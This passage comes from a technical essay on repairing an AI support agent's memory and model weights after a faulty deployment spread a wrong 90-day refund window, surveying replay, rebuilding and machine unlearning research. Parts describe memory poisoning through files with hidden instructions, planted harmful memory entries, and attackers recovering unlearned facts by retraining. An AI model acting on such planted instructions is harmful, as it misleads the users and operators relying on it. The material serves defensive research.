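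A claim with independent support can still be false. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tested rules for accepting a claim into shared memory when a second source repeats it. One rule used perfect information about which sources had copied from others. It rejected every copied or reworded claim, but it accepted independently restated claims in 95% of configurations when they were false and 90% when they were true. An operator can therefore use independence to show that a conclusion doesn't rest on N1, but needs a separate check to show that it's correct.

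### Downgrading instead of deciding

PACMI, the labelling system by Wang and colleagues described earlier, avoids the choice between keeping and removing an entry. It would probably label N4 "needs verification", which suits the entry well because the agent could still read the approval rule but would be warned to check the date.

PACMI presents itself as a truth maintenance system for text, but Doyle's system keeps a belief as long as it has one good justification. When several paths reach a memory, PACMI applies the most severe label, so a single bad path downgrades the memory whatever else supports it. The test data can't show how many sound memories this would downgrade, because every descendant in the data really was affected.

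Most of PACMI's advantage came from a separate check for questions that assume an outdated fact. When the software finds one, it adds the old and current facts to the agent's prompt. On 100 such questions, the agent made 3 errors with the check and 50 without it. The shop could use a similar check, because customers who heard "90 days" from the faulty agent will keep asking questions that assume it, even if the agent's memory is clean.

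### Asking whether each claim still holds

*Impact Is Not Invalidation* (Anand, 2026) argues that working out what a change can affect is a different task from working out what it makes false. The paper uses test functions from Python libraries as its "claims". Each test passes before a code change, and the claim becomes false if the same test fails afterwards. This gives a definite answer without a human or model as judge.

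In one example, a change removes an argument check from the function nth_combination, while the stored claim is about a different function, all_equal. A model asked whether the change preserves the code's behaviour correctly says no, and a memory system using that answer would discard the claim. The same model correctly says yes when asked whether the claim still holds.

Anand compared several methods on 604 claims, a quarter of which had become false. In the table, precision is the share of flagged claims that were false, and recall is the share of false claims that the method flagged. The last three rows use the same inexpensive model.

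| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Flag tests that run the changed code | 0.415 | 0.868 |
| Ask whether the change preserves behaviour | 0.291 | 0.689 |
| Ask whether this claim still holds | 0.794 | 0.715 |
| Ask the same about a prose version of the claim | 0.711 | 0.669 |

The first row uses pytest-testmon, a tool that records which lines of code each test runs. Its dependency information is nearly complete, yet most of the claims it flagged were still true. A stronger model raised the precision of the claim question to 0.974. When Anand showed both models the claim but still asked about the change in general, precision hardly moved, so the wording of the question made the difference.

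These numbers are worse in ordinary use, where only about 1.8% of the claims became false. At that rate, the precision of the claim question with the inexpensive model would fall to 0.174, still far better than testmon's 0.037. The figures could be quite different for a purge, because an operator would ask only about the descendants of a known error. In the refund case, all three descendants of N1 contain a mistake, so lineage alone would flag all three correctly.

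Recall is the bigger concern for a purge. The inexpensive model missed 28% of the false claims, compared with 13% for testmon. Anand gives precision priority because wrongly discarding a claim destroys information, while someone can correct a missed error later. That argument is good against deletion but much weaker against withdrawal, which the operator can reverse.

An operator could combine the two methods by withdrawing all descendants and then asking about each claim before returning it to use. For N4, the question might be: "The refund window is 30 days and the customer ordered on 1 March. Is a refund possible until 30 May?" This is much easier to answer than a general question about whether the correction affects N4. Anand didn't build the method into a memory system, so this remains untested in practice.

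Simply telling the agent that N1 is wrong and letting it reconsider is likely to work less well. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told ten open models to choose the candidate with priority, or the highest scorer if nobody had priority. In some cases, one candidate had both priority and the highest score, so it was still the right choice after the researchers withdrew its priority. The models' accuracy in these cases fell from 100% before the withdrawal to 46.7% after it. When the withdrawal changed the right answer, accuracy was 93.1%.

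Many models apparently abandoned a conclusion when they lost one of the reasons for it. Brief written reasoning raised accuracy in the first kind of case to 74.5%. Telling the models to review the remaining evidence helped much less, with an average gain of 3.2 percentage points across four sets of tasks. The models had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and stronger ones may do better. Still, an agent that is told only that S was unreliable might drop the approval rule along with the refund window. The software can reduce this risk by showing the agent the policy tool's result next to the claim it supports.

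R, "Offer late refunds to calm customers", needs different treatment because it is an instruction and isn't true or false. Anand notes that real memories, unlike test functions, can be vague or only partly checkable. If a model is asked whether R still holds, the answer may well be yes, since late refunds probably do calm customers. Truth maintenance gives a clearer result, because the agent adopted R on the belief that the shop allowed refunds for 90 days, and R has no other support once that belief is removed.

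## The case for rebuilding from clean sources

After checking S, R and N4 claim by claim, the operator still needs corrected texts to put back into memory. To replace S, the operator can give the nightly job N2, N3 and the correct refund window and have it write the summary again. Cutting the wrong claim out of S looks easier, but it wouldn't restore anything the error caused the job to leave out. With N1 in the prompt, the model may have dropped a detail from N2 to keep the summary short, and nobody can tell that from the text of S.

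Yao and colleagues tested cutting out unwanted content in a related setting, the *KV cache*, where a language model stores intermediate results for each word so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again at every step. They removed only the stored results for the unwanted words. The agent's next actions then differed more from those of an otherwise identical agent that had never seen those words than if they had removed nothing, with an average distance of 0.47 instead of 0.38, where 0 means identical actions. The model had computed its results for all later words using the unwanted ones, so those results still depended on them.

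Rebuilding can also remove errors that nobody has found. Suppose the faulty agent also wrote down a wrong delivery fee. The operator could discard everything the agent wrote in those two days and have the sound agent work through the same customer messages and tool results. The new notes should contain neither the 90-day window nor the wrong fee. N2 and N3 would come back because their sources still exist, whereas blocking every entry from the faulty version would lose them. But this works only if the fault was in the agent, because if the policy tool had returned wrong data, a sound agent would write the same wrong notes again.

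*Intrusion recovery for database-backed web applications* (Chandra, Kim and colleagues, 2011) describes a precedent from web security, a system called Warp that repairs sites such as wikis after an attack. The administrator doesn't have to find the attacker's requests. Warp rolls back the affected database rows, applies the security patch as if it had been there from the start, and reruns the affected requests. The malicious requests now do nothing, and other users' edits return. In the shop, the sound version of the agent takes the place of the patch.

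### Rewriting, re-deriving and replaying

The smallest rebuild rewrites one summary, which takes a single model call. This is enough if the agent hasn't yet used the summary to write anything else. In the refund case, it would correct S but leave R and N4 unchanged.

A larger rebuild re-derives every affected object in order, starting with the notes and then writing S, R and N4 from them. MemoRepair's regeneration step works this way. Even rebuilding a whole store is manageable. In one of their tests, Ameur and colleagues had a model write 967 memories from 2,795 messages, so rewriting them all would take at most a few thousand model calls. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends designing for this from the start. The system keeps an unchangeable record of its inputs, separate from every summary and extracted fact, and builds a new derived store from that record when the old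 one proves wrong.

The largest rebuild replays the agent's run. The agent answers the messages and calls its tools again, then writes new notes. Replay can produce entries that re-derivation can't. With a correct S, the sound agent might have asked the policy tool about refunds as well as approvals and saved the answer. The original agent never asked about refunds, so re-derivation has no entry from which to recover that answer. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) proposes an architecture for replay in which an event log is the only authoritative record. The software can rebuild the agent's working memory from the log, or copy the log up to any point and let the agent continue differently from there.

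### Why exact repair takes T − τ + 1 steps

Yao and colleagues worked out how much of a run the software has to replay to exactly match the twin that was never exposed to the unwanted content z. As before, a fixed rule F updates the agent's state X_t with each observation, and X_t^{−z} is the twin's state. Suppose the run has T steps and z first appears at step τ.

Before step τ, the two agents are identical:

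X_t = X_t^{−z} for every t ≤ τ − 1.

They start in the same state, and the same rule takes them to the same next state as long as they receive the same observations. The software can therefore reuse everything up to step τ − 1.

Every state from step τ onwards is suspect, because each step reads the agent's whole current state, which may now depend on z. A later note could still be unaffected, but to certify that, the software would have to show which parts of the state the model used, and ordinary logs don't record this.

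The number of steps follows from these two facts. In the worst case, z changes every state from step τ on, so the latest stored state that the twin also passes through is X_{τ−1}. Each use of F moves the repaired agent forward by one step. To reach step T, the software has to redo steps τ, τ + 1 and so on up to T, which makes

T − (τ − 1) = T − τ + 1 steps.

If the 90-day figure enters at step 15 of a 20-step run, the software reuses steps 1 to 14 and replays steps 15 to 20. It therefore runs 6 steps, compared with 20 for a complete restart. If the figure enters at step 1, replay saves no steps.

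For a faulty agent, τ should be the first step that the faulty version took, even if that version wrote N1 later. If it took over at step 12, the operator should replay nine steps. Starting at step 15 would keep any unnoticed mistakes from steps 12 to 14.

The bound fits one long session, where the model sees the whole conversation at every step. With long-term memory, the software can usually skip more steps, because each prompt contains only a few retrieved entries. If the log shows that the agent answered another customer without N1 or any of its descendants in the prompt, that answer didn't depend on them. But a corrected entry might come up in searches that missed the old one, so before skipping a step, the software should rerun that step's search on the repaired store and check that it returns the same entries.

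### What replay assumes

The proof needs three conditions: fixed randomness, the observations the twin would have received, and no committed effects outside the system after the fault.

Models usually pick each word partly at random, so the proof requires either no randomness or the same random choices in both runs. Hosted models don't guarantee this. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that their answers can vary even at temperature zero, the setting that always picks the most probable word. Operators who run their own models can get repeatable output, though LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%.

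This condition matters less than it seems for an operator correcting an error, since any note that a sound agent might have written will do. But it affects where the replay can start. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) describes a simulation interrupted by a transport error. When the researchers ran it again with the same model, prompts and random seeds, even the part before the interruption came out differently, so they replaced the whole run instead of attaching a new ending to the old beginning. To reuse the steps before a fault, the operator needs the stored state, because rerunning those steps may produce a different one.

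The second condition can fail quickly. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) studied agents that browse websites. The researchers removed the agent's chosen first action from its options and let it continue. One step later, the original and altered runs chose the same action in only 28% of pairs. The pages they had reached shared only about half of their words, so a recording of the original pages was of little use. In the shop, replay can reuse the policy tool's recorded answer about approvals. But if the agent asks a new question, the software has to query the tool again, and the policy may have changed since March.

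*Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (Nakajima, 2026) separates several claims that developers make when they use the word "replay". One is that software can rebuild an agent's state from a log, and another is that the agent can continue the run from there. Nakajima checked 317,296 possible stopping points in 5,540 public run logs, and the software could rebuild the state at all of them. But the agent could not safely continue from about 11% of them, which fell between a request to a model and its answer. At another 38%, the software had to reuse a recorded model answer instead of asking for a new one.

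The third condition rules out effects such as a payment. A copy of the log can leave out the refund that the faulty agent approved on day 74, but the customer still has the money. Yao and colleagues only simulate such actions during replay, which prevents a second refund but doesn't reverse the first. None of the 121 real copied runs that Nakajima examined crossed an action with outside effects, so they provide no evidence about this case.

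### Costs, and removal without replay

Yao and colleagues tested replay in 280 short episodes, mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The unwanted content entered through a memory or a tool result, and 12 more turns followed. The table shows how many tokens (words or word fragments) each method had to reprocess, and how much the agent's next action differed from the twin's.

| Method | Tokens recomputed | Distance from the twin's actions |
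|---|---|---|
| Leave everything in place | 36 | 0.37 |
| Remove the content and its descendants, rebuild nothing | 36 | 0.22 |
| Delete the exact wording everywhere and reload the transcript | 220 | 0.39 |
| Restart and run everything again | 1,235 | 0 |
| Restart, with ordinary caching of the unchanged beginning | 202 | 0 |
| Replay from the fault | 133 | 0 |

Deletion without replay removed the content, and no test question elicited it. But the agent still acted differently from its twin because it lacked the summaries and plans that the twin would have written.

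Replay recomputed about one-ninth as many tokens as a full restart, but ordinary caching accounts for roughly 94% of that saving. The rest depends on knowing which later turns are unrelated to the unwanted content, and an operator rarely knows this. In the test, half of the later turns were unrelated, and the test software had this information. It could load those turns from the record, which is faster than having the model generate them again. When every later turn depended on the content, replay and the cached restart required exactly the same amount of computation.

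As predicted, replay used fewer tokens when the fault came later. In one set of episodes, it used 1,218 tokens when the faulty content was in the first turn and 162 when it was in the last, while a full restart always used 1,330. These sessions were tiny compared with a support agent's history, where replay could save many more tokens.

### Replaying only the steps that write memory

*Selective Revocation and Replay* (Uyar, 2026) describes a way to rebuild memory without replaying whole conversations. Once someone has identified the bad source, the software withdraws every stored item derived from it and reruns only the steps that wrote to memory, using cleaned inputs. If one of those steps depended on something the software can't clean, the software restores an earlier checkpoint and reruns everything after it, which Uyar calls coarse rollback.

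The tests simulate an attack. In the first session, the agent reads a file with hidden instructions, and in the second it collects harmless facts. After the repair, a third session tests whether the attack still works, and a fourth tests whether the agent remembers the harmless facts. Uyar combined eight task sequences with two kinds of memory and two kinds of attack, which gives only 32 histories. To make the results repeatable, Uyar replaced the language model with a fixed program. The table covers the openly worded attacks, because the disguised ones had little lasting effect even without a repair.

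| Method | Attack still works | Harmless facts recalled | Model calls, separate notes | Model calls, rolling summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | Yes | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Withdraw descendants only | No | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Coarse rollback | No | 75% | 17 | 17 |
| Selective replay | No | 75% | 9 | 17 |

The eight calls made without any repair presumably come from the follow-up sessions. If so, selective replay added about one call, compared with nine for coarse rollback.

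That advantage disappeared when the memory was a *rolling summary*, a single text that the agent keeps updating. Selective replay fell back to coarse rollback every time, probably because each version draws on the one before it, so every version after the fault is suspect. An operator who wants repairs to redo less work should therefore store separate notes and write summaries from them, as the shop does.

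Uyar also tried the method with a real model, Qwen2.5-14B, on two of the task sequences with separate notes. The attack persisted in all six runs without repair, but in all six with selective replay it stopped working and the agent recalled the harmless facts. In one sequence, the hidden instructions told the agent to look up travel reimbursements in a restricted file. After the software withdrew four objects and reran two writing steps, the agent used the public policy again and still remembered a contractor's meal allowance. Runs with rolling summaries were less stable, and Uyar doesn't count them as evidence.

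### When the original records are gone

Rebuilding requires source material, but many systems discard conversations after summarising them. Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, measured how this affects later corrections. In a typical case, the model had calculated the cost of seven notebooks at $4 each and nine pens at $2 each. It had accepted a wrong subtotal of $27 for the pens, so its total was $55 instead of $46. One version of the memory kept the conclusion, and another of about the same length kept the list of items. Kwon then told the model where the error was without giving the right answer.

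The model could recalculate the total from the list but not from the conclusion alone. Using a larger model or padding the note with neutral text didn't help. On τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools, models recovered the right action 60–100% of the time when the memory kept its source and at most 14% of the time when it didn't.

Four of the eight models Kwon compared gave the old wrong answer when their memory held only the conclusion, but answered that they didn't know when it was empty. If the shop has lost the records behind S, it should withdraw S rather than ask a model to correct it, because the model may repeat the error.

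The operator can easily restore the refund window by looking it up and entering 30 days. The customer's preference for email is harder to restore. If the original message is gone, the only evidence is N2, which the faulty agent wrote, so the operator has to trust that note or ask the customer again.

### Customers who answered a faulty agent

Replay reuses customers' original messages, but some of those messages were responses to the error. A customer who heard "90 days" may have answered, "Great, I'll send it back in May." If the sound agent says "30 days" in the replay, that reply no longer makes sense, and the agent might record it as an agreed return date. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover human messages that would have been different without the error.

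Warp partly solves this problem for websites. It records which element of a page a user clicked or edited. During the repair, it repeats the action if that element is unchanged and tries to merge edits to text. If neither works, it flags a conflict for someone to resolve. In six repair scenarios with about 100 users each, Chandra and colleagues found no conflicts in four, one in the fifth and three in the sixth.

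In a conversation, the software could compare the agent's old and new replies instead of page elements. If the difference affects the customer's next message, the software could stop there and ask the operator. This would probably flag more conflicts than Warp did, because customers react to the content of an answer, whereas much of a web page stays the same after a repair.

Re-derivation mostly avoids the problem because it treats the transcript as a record of what happened and doesn't simulate a different conversation. The model can use the customer's reply to identify the preceding answer as wrong and write a suitable note.

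A perfect replay can leave the shop with a misleading memory. The never-exposed twin has no record that anyone promised this customer a 90-day refund window, but the customer remembers the promise and may hold the shop to it. The rebuilt memory should include a new note: "On 2 March, a faulty agent told this customer that the refund window was 90 days." It should also record any refund already paid. In *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2010) use *compensating actions* for effects that their system can't undo on the repaired computer. Similarly, the shop might send the customer a message explaining the mistake.

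### Errors that rewriting adds

The most serious evidence against rebuilding comes from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. They gave GPT-5.4 19 visual puzzles that it had solved without any memory. The model then wrote lessons from the correct solutions and revised them after each puzzle. With these lessons in its prompt, its accuracy on the same puzzles fell from 100% to about 54%. (The abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the results in the body show that it is the accuracy.)

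The starting figure of 100% exaggerates the fall, because the researchers chose puzzles that the model had already solved. On a wider set of 33 puzzles, accuracy over ten runs was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten rounds. That is still a large loss, given that every lesson came from a correct solution.

Zhang and colleagues tested which part of the process caused the damage by varying what the model could do at each update. The table shows the model's accuracy on unseen puzzles after 400 updates. Its accuracy without any memory was 38.6%.

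| How the model updates its lessons | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrites existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only adds lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes lessons, with the old ones in view | 64.0% |
| Only adds lessons, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keeps the original solutions and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

Rewriting lessons in place gave the worst results, while allowing deletions helped. Hiding the old lessons also helped when the model updated its lessons after every puzzle, probably because mistakes in the old lessons could no longer shape the new ones. It didn't help when the model updated them after every eight puzzles.

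For a purge, these results favour writing S once from the original records over patching it repeatedly. In ten repeats with the first 19 puzzles, accuracy averaged 70.0% when the model wrote its lessons in one pass and 55.8% when it updated them one puzzle at a time. The operator should also keep the old S and R out of the prompt.

Even a single pass loses information, though, and the best result came from writing no lessons. If the original records are short enough to search directly, the operator might not need to replace R. These experiments tested general problem-solving lessons, which are closer to R than to S. A model has fewer chances to make a mistake when it summarizes three plain facts.

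In *MemShift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models derive the right value after something has changed. They simulated a year of a person's emails, meetings and tasks, and had a model derive 48 items from them. Most were facts the model could read from a record, such as a contact's employer. Six depended on the person's own definitions. For example, "important contacts" were people with at least a certain number of one-off meetings in a recent period.

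After records changed, Qwen3.5-9B derived 89.1% of the changed ordinary facts correctly, nearly as many as an exact calculation did, but it got only 16.3% of the items based on definitions right. None of the four open models exceeded 25% on those items after any kind of change, while exact calculation got at least 91% right. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored higher than the open models, with 91.8% when it saw every relevant record and 50.0% when it saw only a selection. A complete derivation took up to about 44,000 tokens.

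The refund window is an ordinary fact, so even a small model should handle it when the policy is in the prompt. But if the shop's memory also lists "customers with three or more late refunds this year", a program should count them. Xu and colleagues had Qwen write such programs, which closed most of the gap to exact calculation. However, the programs sometimes returned values from records that no longer existed. This matters for purges, so each program has to check that its sources still exist.

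### What to store before anything goes wrong

An operator can't create the material for a rebuild after a fault. The software has to save it during normal operation.

| What to store | Why a rebuild needs it |
|---|---|
| Customer messages, tool results and documents, unchanged and with dates | The sound agent writes its new notes from them |
| The full prompt behind each summary or reflection, including retrieved entries | The operator can repeat the step with only the faulty text replaced |
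| The model version and settings for each summary | A repeat with another model may differ for reasons unrelated to the fault |
| A mark on each entry for the deployment that wrote it | The operator can find everything the faulty agent wrote |
| Checkpoints of the agent's state | Replay can start just before the fault |
| Payments, emails and other outside actions | Replay must not repeat them, and the new memory has to mention them |

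In the refund case, the deployment mark leads to N1, N2 and N3, and the stored prompts lead from there to S, R and N4. Searching for suspicious text is a poor substitute for these records. *memorywire* (2026) reports a test in which researchers planted 30 harmful entries in an agent's memory and compared ways to clean it. Records of where each entry came from helped most. Scanning for suspicious content scored 0.036 out of 1, hardly better than doing nothing, because the planted entries looked like ordinary facts.

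The prompt must include everything the model saw when it wrote the item. When Xu and colleagues tracked only the records that the model had cited, they missed 16.9% of the items that changed after edits to the records. Many of these changes came from records added after the model wrote the item, so it couldn't have cited them. Their more reliable method stored each item with the number of events in each of its sources, the version of the definition, and the model that wrote it. When any of these changed, the software derived the item again. But in a store that often received new records, this meant rewriting almost everything at every check.

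Older repair systems give a rough idea of how much storage logging needs. Warp added 2–3.2 gigabytes of logs per day and reduced the number of pages a server could deliver by 24–27%. Kim and colleagues' system, which logs a whole computer, needed 4–150 gigabytes per day. An agent's log should usually be much smaller because it is mostly text. The checkpoints in Yao and colleagues' tests took up at most 4.4 kilobytes because they pointed to stored data instead of copying it.

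The repair itself can still be slow. In four of its six test scenarios, Warp reran between 0.8% and 2.1% of the database queries. In the other two, the patch affected nearly every request, so Warp reran 81% and 94% of the queries, which took nine to ten times as long as the original activity. A faulty agent that served every customer for two days would be closer to those two cases.

Keeping the original records also conflicts with privacy, because they contain everything customers have told the agent, including things that some will later ask the shop to delete. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* treats this raw record as sensitive for that reason. If a customer has a message deleted, a later rebuild will lack it too, so the shop has to decide how long it wants to be able to repair its agent's memory and keep the records for that long.

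## The case for treating the problem as machine unlearning

Rebuilding the memory perfectly doesn't solve the problem if the shop has already trained its model on the old one. Suppose it trains the support model on the agent's notes every week so that the agent needs fewer searches. The 90-day window then becomes part of the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, and the agent can repeat it even after the operator has removed every text that mentions it. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) discusses methods of this kind, which remove the need for an index by training a network to reproduce what a search would have found.

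*Machine unlearning* means removing the influence of particular training data from a model's weights without retraining the whole model. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) traces the idea to Cao and Yang in 2015 and Bourtoule and colleagues in 2021. Bourtoule and colleagues divided the training data into separate shards and trained a model on each. To remove an item, they retrained only the model whose shard contained it. With 20 equal shards, removing one note takes about a twentieth of the work of full retraining. But an agent that repeats its errors would probably spread the 90-day window over many shards, and the shop would have to retrain the model for each.

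### Exact and approximate methods

Let D be all the training data, D_f the part to forget and D_r the rest. A is the training procedure, so A(D) is the original model. An unlearning method U is exact if

U(A(D), D_f) has the same distribution as A(D_r).

The definition compares distributions because training involves randomness, so two runs on the same data give different weights. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to August 2026, points out that giving the same answers to a finite list of prompts doesn't meet this standard. Sharded retraining meets it because the new model for the affected shard never sees the forgotten item.

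Approximate methods adjust the existing weights instead. Most of them minimise a sum such as

J(θ) = λ_f L_f(θ) + λ_r L_r(θ),

where θ stands for the weights. L_f is high while the model still reproduces the forgotten data, L_r is high if the model has become worse on the retained data, and the two λ set the balance. The simplest version of L_f gives *gradient ascent*, which is ordinary training in reverse. It makes the forgotten text less likely at each step, but doesn't specify what the model should produce instead.

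Exact unlearning requires a trained model to match a twin that was never exposed to the data, the same standard applied earlier to an agent's memory. Unlearning researchers also routinely measure both what a model has forgotten and what it has kept, which is useful for any purge. The best argument for the comparison is that once training has mixed the notes into the weights, the operator has no separate entry to delete and no lineage graph to follow. The operator must then either retrain the model or use an unlearning method.

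Unlearning research also covers the case where an operator has found only some of the bad data. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, existing methods degrade rapidly when developers have identified less than 80% of the bad data. An operator who has found seven of a faulty agent's ten wrong notes is below that level.

### Whether the right answer comes back

Most tests of unlearning use private or invented facts, but Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) used false claims about real people in *RESTOR*. They started with Llama-3 8B, a small open model that correctly answered 65.8% of 1,051 questions about 50 famous people. They then trained it on 3,000 passages containing errors, such as a wrong birthplace for Nelson Mandela. In one version of the experiment, this reduced its accuracy to 45.7%.

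The researchers applied three unlearning methods to the error-filled passages without supplying the right answers. The first was gradient ascent. The second, KL, moves the model's predictions on those passages as far as possible from what they were. The third, negative preference optimization (NPO), treats the passages as examples of bad answers. Its penalty grows with log(1 + r^β), where r is a word's new probability divided by its old one and β is a constant, so the pressure to change fades as r approaches zero. Under gradient ascent, the pressure doesn't fade. The table covers questions the model answered correctly before the faulty training and incorrectly after it.

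| Method | Right answer restored | New wrong answer | Old error kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 73.4% | 20.2% | 6.4% |
| KL | 39.2% | 49.7% | 11.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 21.3% | 66.3% | 12.4% |

All three methods removed most of the errors, but gradient ascent usually replaced them with different ones. A test that checked only whether the model repeated the original error would have missed this.

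NPO could restore the right answers because the model had learned them earlier. It did best on the kinds of fact the original model had learned well, such as citizenship, and usually failed on causes of death. A general-purpose model has probably never learned this shop's refund window. Unless an earlier round of training included the policy, removing "90 days" would leave the model to guess.

None of the methods could undo more widespread damage. When the researchers inserted five of the people into hundreds of unrelated contexts by replacing common names in Wikipedia passages, accuracy on those people fell from 67.3% to 30.9%, and the best method raised it only to 32.4%. Two days of varied mistakes by a support agent might be closer to this case than to a single repeated error.

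A saved copy of the model from before the fault can help. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, train such a copy on the bad data alone and record how its weights change. If θ₀ are the old weights and θ₁ the weights after this training, the corrected model is

θ_new = θ_D − α(θ₁ − θ₀),

where θ_D are the current weights and α sets the size of the correction. The model therefore keeps most of what it has learned since the copy was made, which the shop would lose by going back to the copy itself.

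On the RESTOR questions, this raised the accuracy of a related Llama model from 44.3% to 64.0%, compared with 64.8% for a model that had never seen the errors. NPO reached only 48.5%, although it had nearly matched the clean model in the original study. In that study, both the faulty training and the repair changed only the same small set of added weights, which may have made the errors easier to remove.

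No method was best on every measure. In a test with invented authors, a method called RMU stopped the model from giving 92% of the unwanted answers, compared with 84% for the checkpoint method. But RMU often did this by making the model refuse to answer. The RMU model's answers most resembled those of a model never exposed to the unwanted data in only 8% of cases, compared with 42% for the checkpoint method.

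### How forgotten content returns

Forgotten content can also come back. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether an attacker who had some of the facts a model was supposed to have forgotten could recover others by training the model on them. According to a summary by MATS, a research training programme, this training restored 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning.

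Newer methods have reduced the problem but not solved it. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models treated with gradient ascent or NPO quickly relearned the forgotten material. A new method resisted relearning better but still fell short of retraining. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that methods tended to be either reversible or too destructive. In the reversible cases, emphasising keywords in the prompt was enough to recover the knowledge.

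The shop could accidentally teach its model the wrong refund window again if next week's training data still contains a few of the faulty agent's notes. A deliberate attack to recover it is unlikely.

Even routine compression can restore an error that unlearning removed. Developers often *quantize* a model, rounding its weights so that it runs on cheaper hardware. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.32 to 0.34 and quantization rounds to the nearest tenth, both values become 0.3 and the change disappears. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) explains that if this happens to enough weights, the compressed model behaves much as it did before unlearning. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* that compression harms forgetting more than general usefulness.

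Some methods hold up better under compression. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tested one after rounding each weight to four bits, or 16 possible values. The score for remembered knowledge rose by 9.4 points to 28.8 on news articles but fell by 5.4 points to 25.5 on books. The shop should therefore test the compressed model its customers will use.

### Backflow between memory and weights

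An agent with long-term memory has to forget an error in two places, its memory and its model's weights. Wang and colleagues, whose blocklist for medical agents came up earlier, describe a loop between the two that they call *backflow*. If the shop cleans only the memory, the model can still answer "90 days" from its weights, and the software saves that answer as a new note. If the shop cleans only the weights, the agent can still read the error in S, and the next round of training can put it back into the weights.

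The Synchronized Backflow Unlearning method cleans the agent's memory before training the weights, so that the training doesn't draw on text the agent is supposed to forget. To clean the memory, it blocks the unwanted entries, follows the dependency graph to the objects derived from them, and then deletes the entries and their vectors.

The training makes the model uncertain about the forgotten questions. A second copy of the network, with random weights and no training, serves as the example to imitate. The model minimises

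L(θ) = L_CE + λ_F T² L_KL.

L_CE is the usual training loss, which rewards correct answers, computed on the retained questions. L_KL is computed on the forgotten questions and measures how far the model's predicted probabilities are from those of the untrained network. The temperature T makes both sets of probabilities more even before they are compared. λ_F sets how strongly the model should forget.

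As a simplified example, suppose the only possible refund windows are 14, 30, 60 and 90 days, and the untrained network gives each a probability of 0.25. A model that gives 90 days a probability of 0.85 and the others 0.05 each has a loss of

0.85 ln(0.85/0.25) + 3 × 0.05 ln(0.05/0.25) ≈ 0.80.

A model that is equally confident in the 30-day window has the same loss. The loss is zero only if the model considers all four windows equally likely.

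Wang and colleagues tested the method with a medical model of 8 billion parameters and a memory of 2,000 entries. The table shows results after they asked it to forget 100 questions from MedQA, a medical exam dataset. Sequential LoRA trains a small set of added weights on one chunk of data at a time. The privacy score reflects whether an attacker can tell from the model's errors which questions it was trained on. A score of 1 means the attacker does no better than chance.

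| Method | Forgotten questions right | Unseen questions right | Privacy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 89.3% | 91.0% | 0.727 |
| Sequential LoRA | 89.3% | 88.7% | 0.717 |
| Gradient ascent | 89.0% | 87.0% | 0.764 |
| Backflow method, memory only | 85.7% | 88.3% | 0.758 |
| Backflow method, weights only | 74.3% | 91.0% | 0.834 |
| Backflow method, both | 73.0% | 92.5% | 0.895 |

The headline 24.8% improvement in privacy is relative to Sequential LoRA, which scored slightly worse than the original model. The improvement is about 17% relative to gradient ascent, the best alternative in that test.

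It's less clear whether 73.0% is the right result on the forgotten questions. The original model did about as well on questions it had never seen, so an identical model that had never seen the forgotten questions might also answer around 90% of them correctly. If so, the method may have removed sound medical knowledge. However, in a test with another question set, a memory rebuilt from only the retained entries scored 72.0% on the forgotten questions, almost the same as the full method's 71.3%.

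The results support treating both memory and weights, though the weights account for most of the change. They provide less evidence about which to treat first, because the ablations compare each half of the method with the whole without reversing the order.

### A rule that removes and a procedure that keeps

The memory half of the method has an inconsistency that matters for the refund case. Its formal rule defines the dependency closure Dep(D_F) as every summary, reflection or knowledge-graph node reachable from the forgotten entries D_F. The rule then removes the whole closure:

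S′ = S \ Dep(D_F), and likewise for reflections and graph nodes.

In this formula, S is the set of all summaries, and S′ is what remains. For N1, the rule removes the shop's summary and the reflection R.

The procedure does something else. It keeps a *reference count* for each object and lowers the count when the software deletes an entry connected to it. It removes objects whose count reaches zero, preserves those that still depend on retained memories, and marks reflections as outdated. The shop's summary has three sources, so deleting N1 would lower its count from three to two, and the summary would stay. (Wang and colleagues define the count as the number of objects that depend on an entry, but the procedure makes sense only if it counts an object's remaining sources.)

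The two versions therefore produce opposite results for the same summary. The formal rule loses the customer's email preference and the approval rule. The procedure keeps both, but it also keeps the 90-day window unless the software rewrites the text as well. The count has the same weakness as the lenient support test in rollback repair.

Neither version clearly covers N4 or the written-back answer N5. The closure includes only summaries, reflections and graph nodes. If the software files later notes as ordinary dialogue records, those notes stay even though they are reachable from N1.

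### MemoRepair's tests on trained skills

Zhao and colleagues also compared seven unlearning methods within MemoRepair for skills stored in a model's weights. They used a version of ToolLLaMA-7B whose skill in calling software tools came from a *LoRA adapter*, a small set of added weights that developers can train separately from the main model. The lineage graph supplied the data to forget and the data to keep. The table includes five of the seven methods and full retraining.

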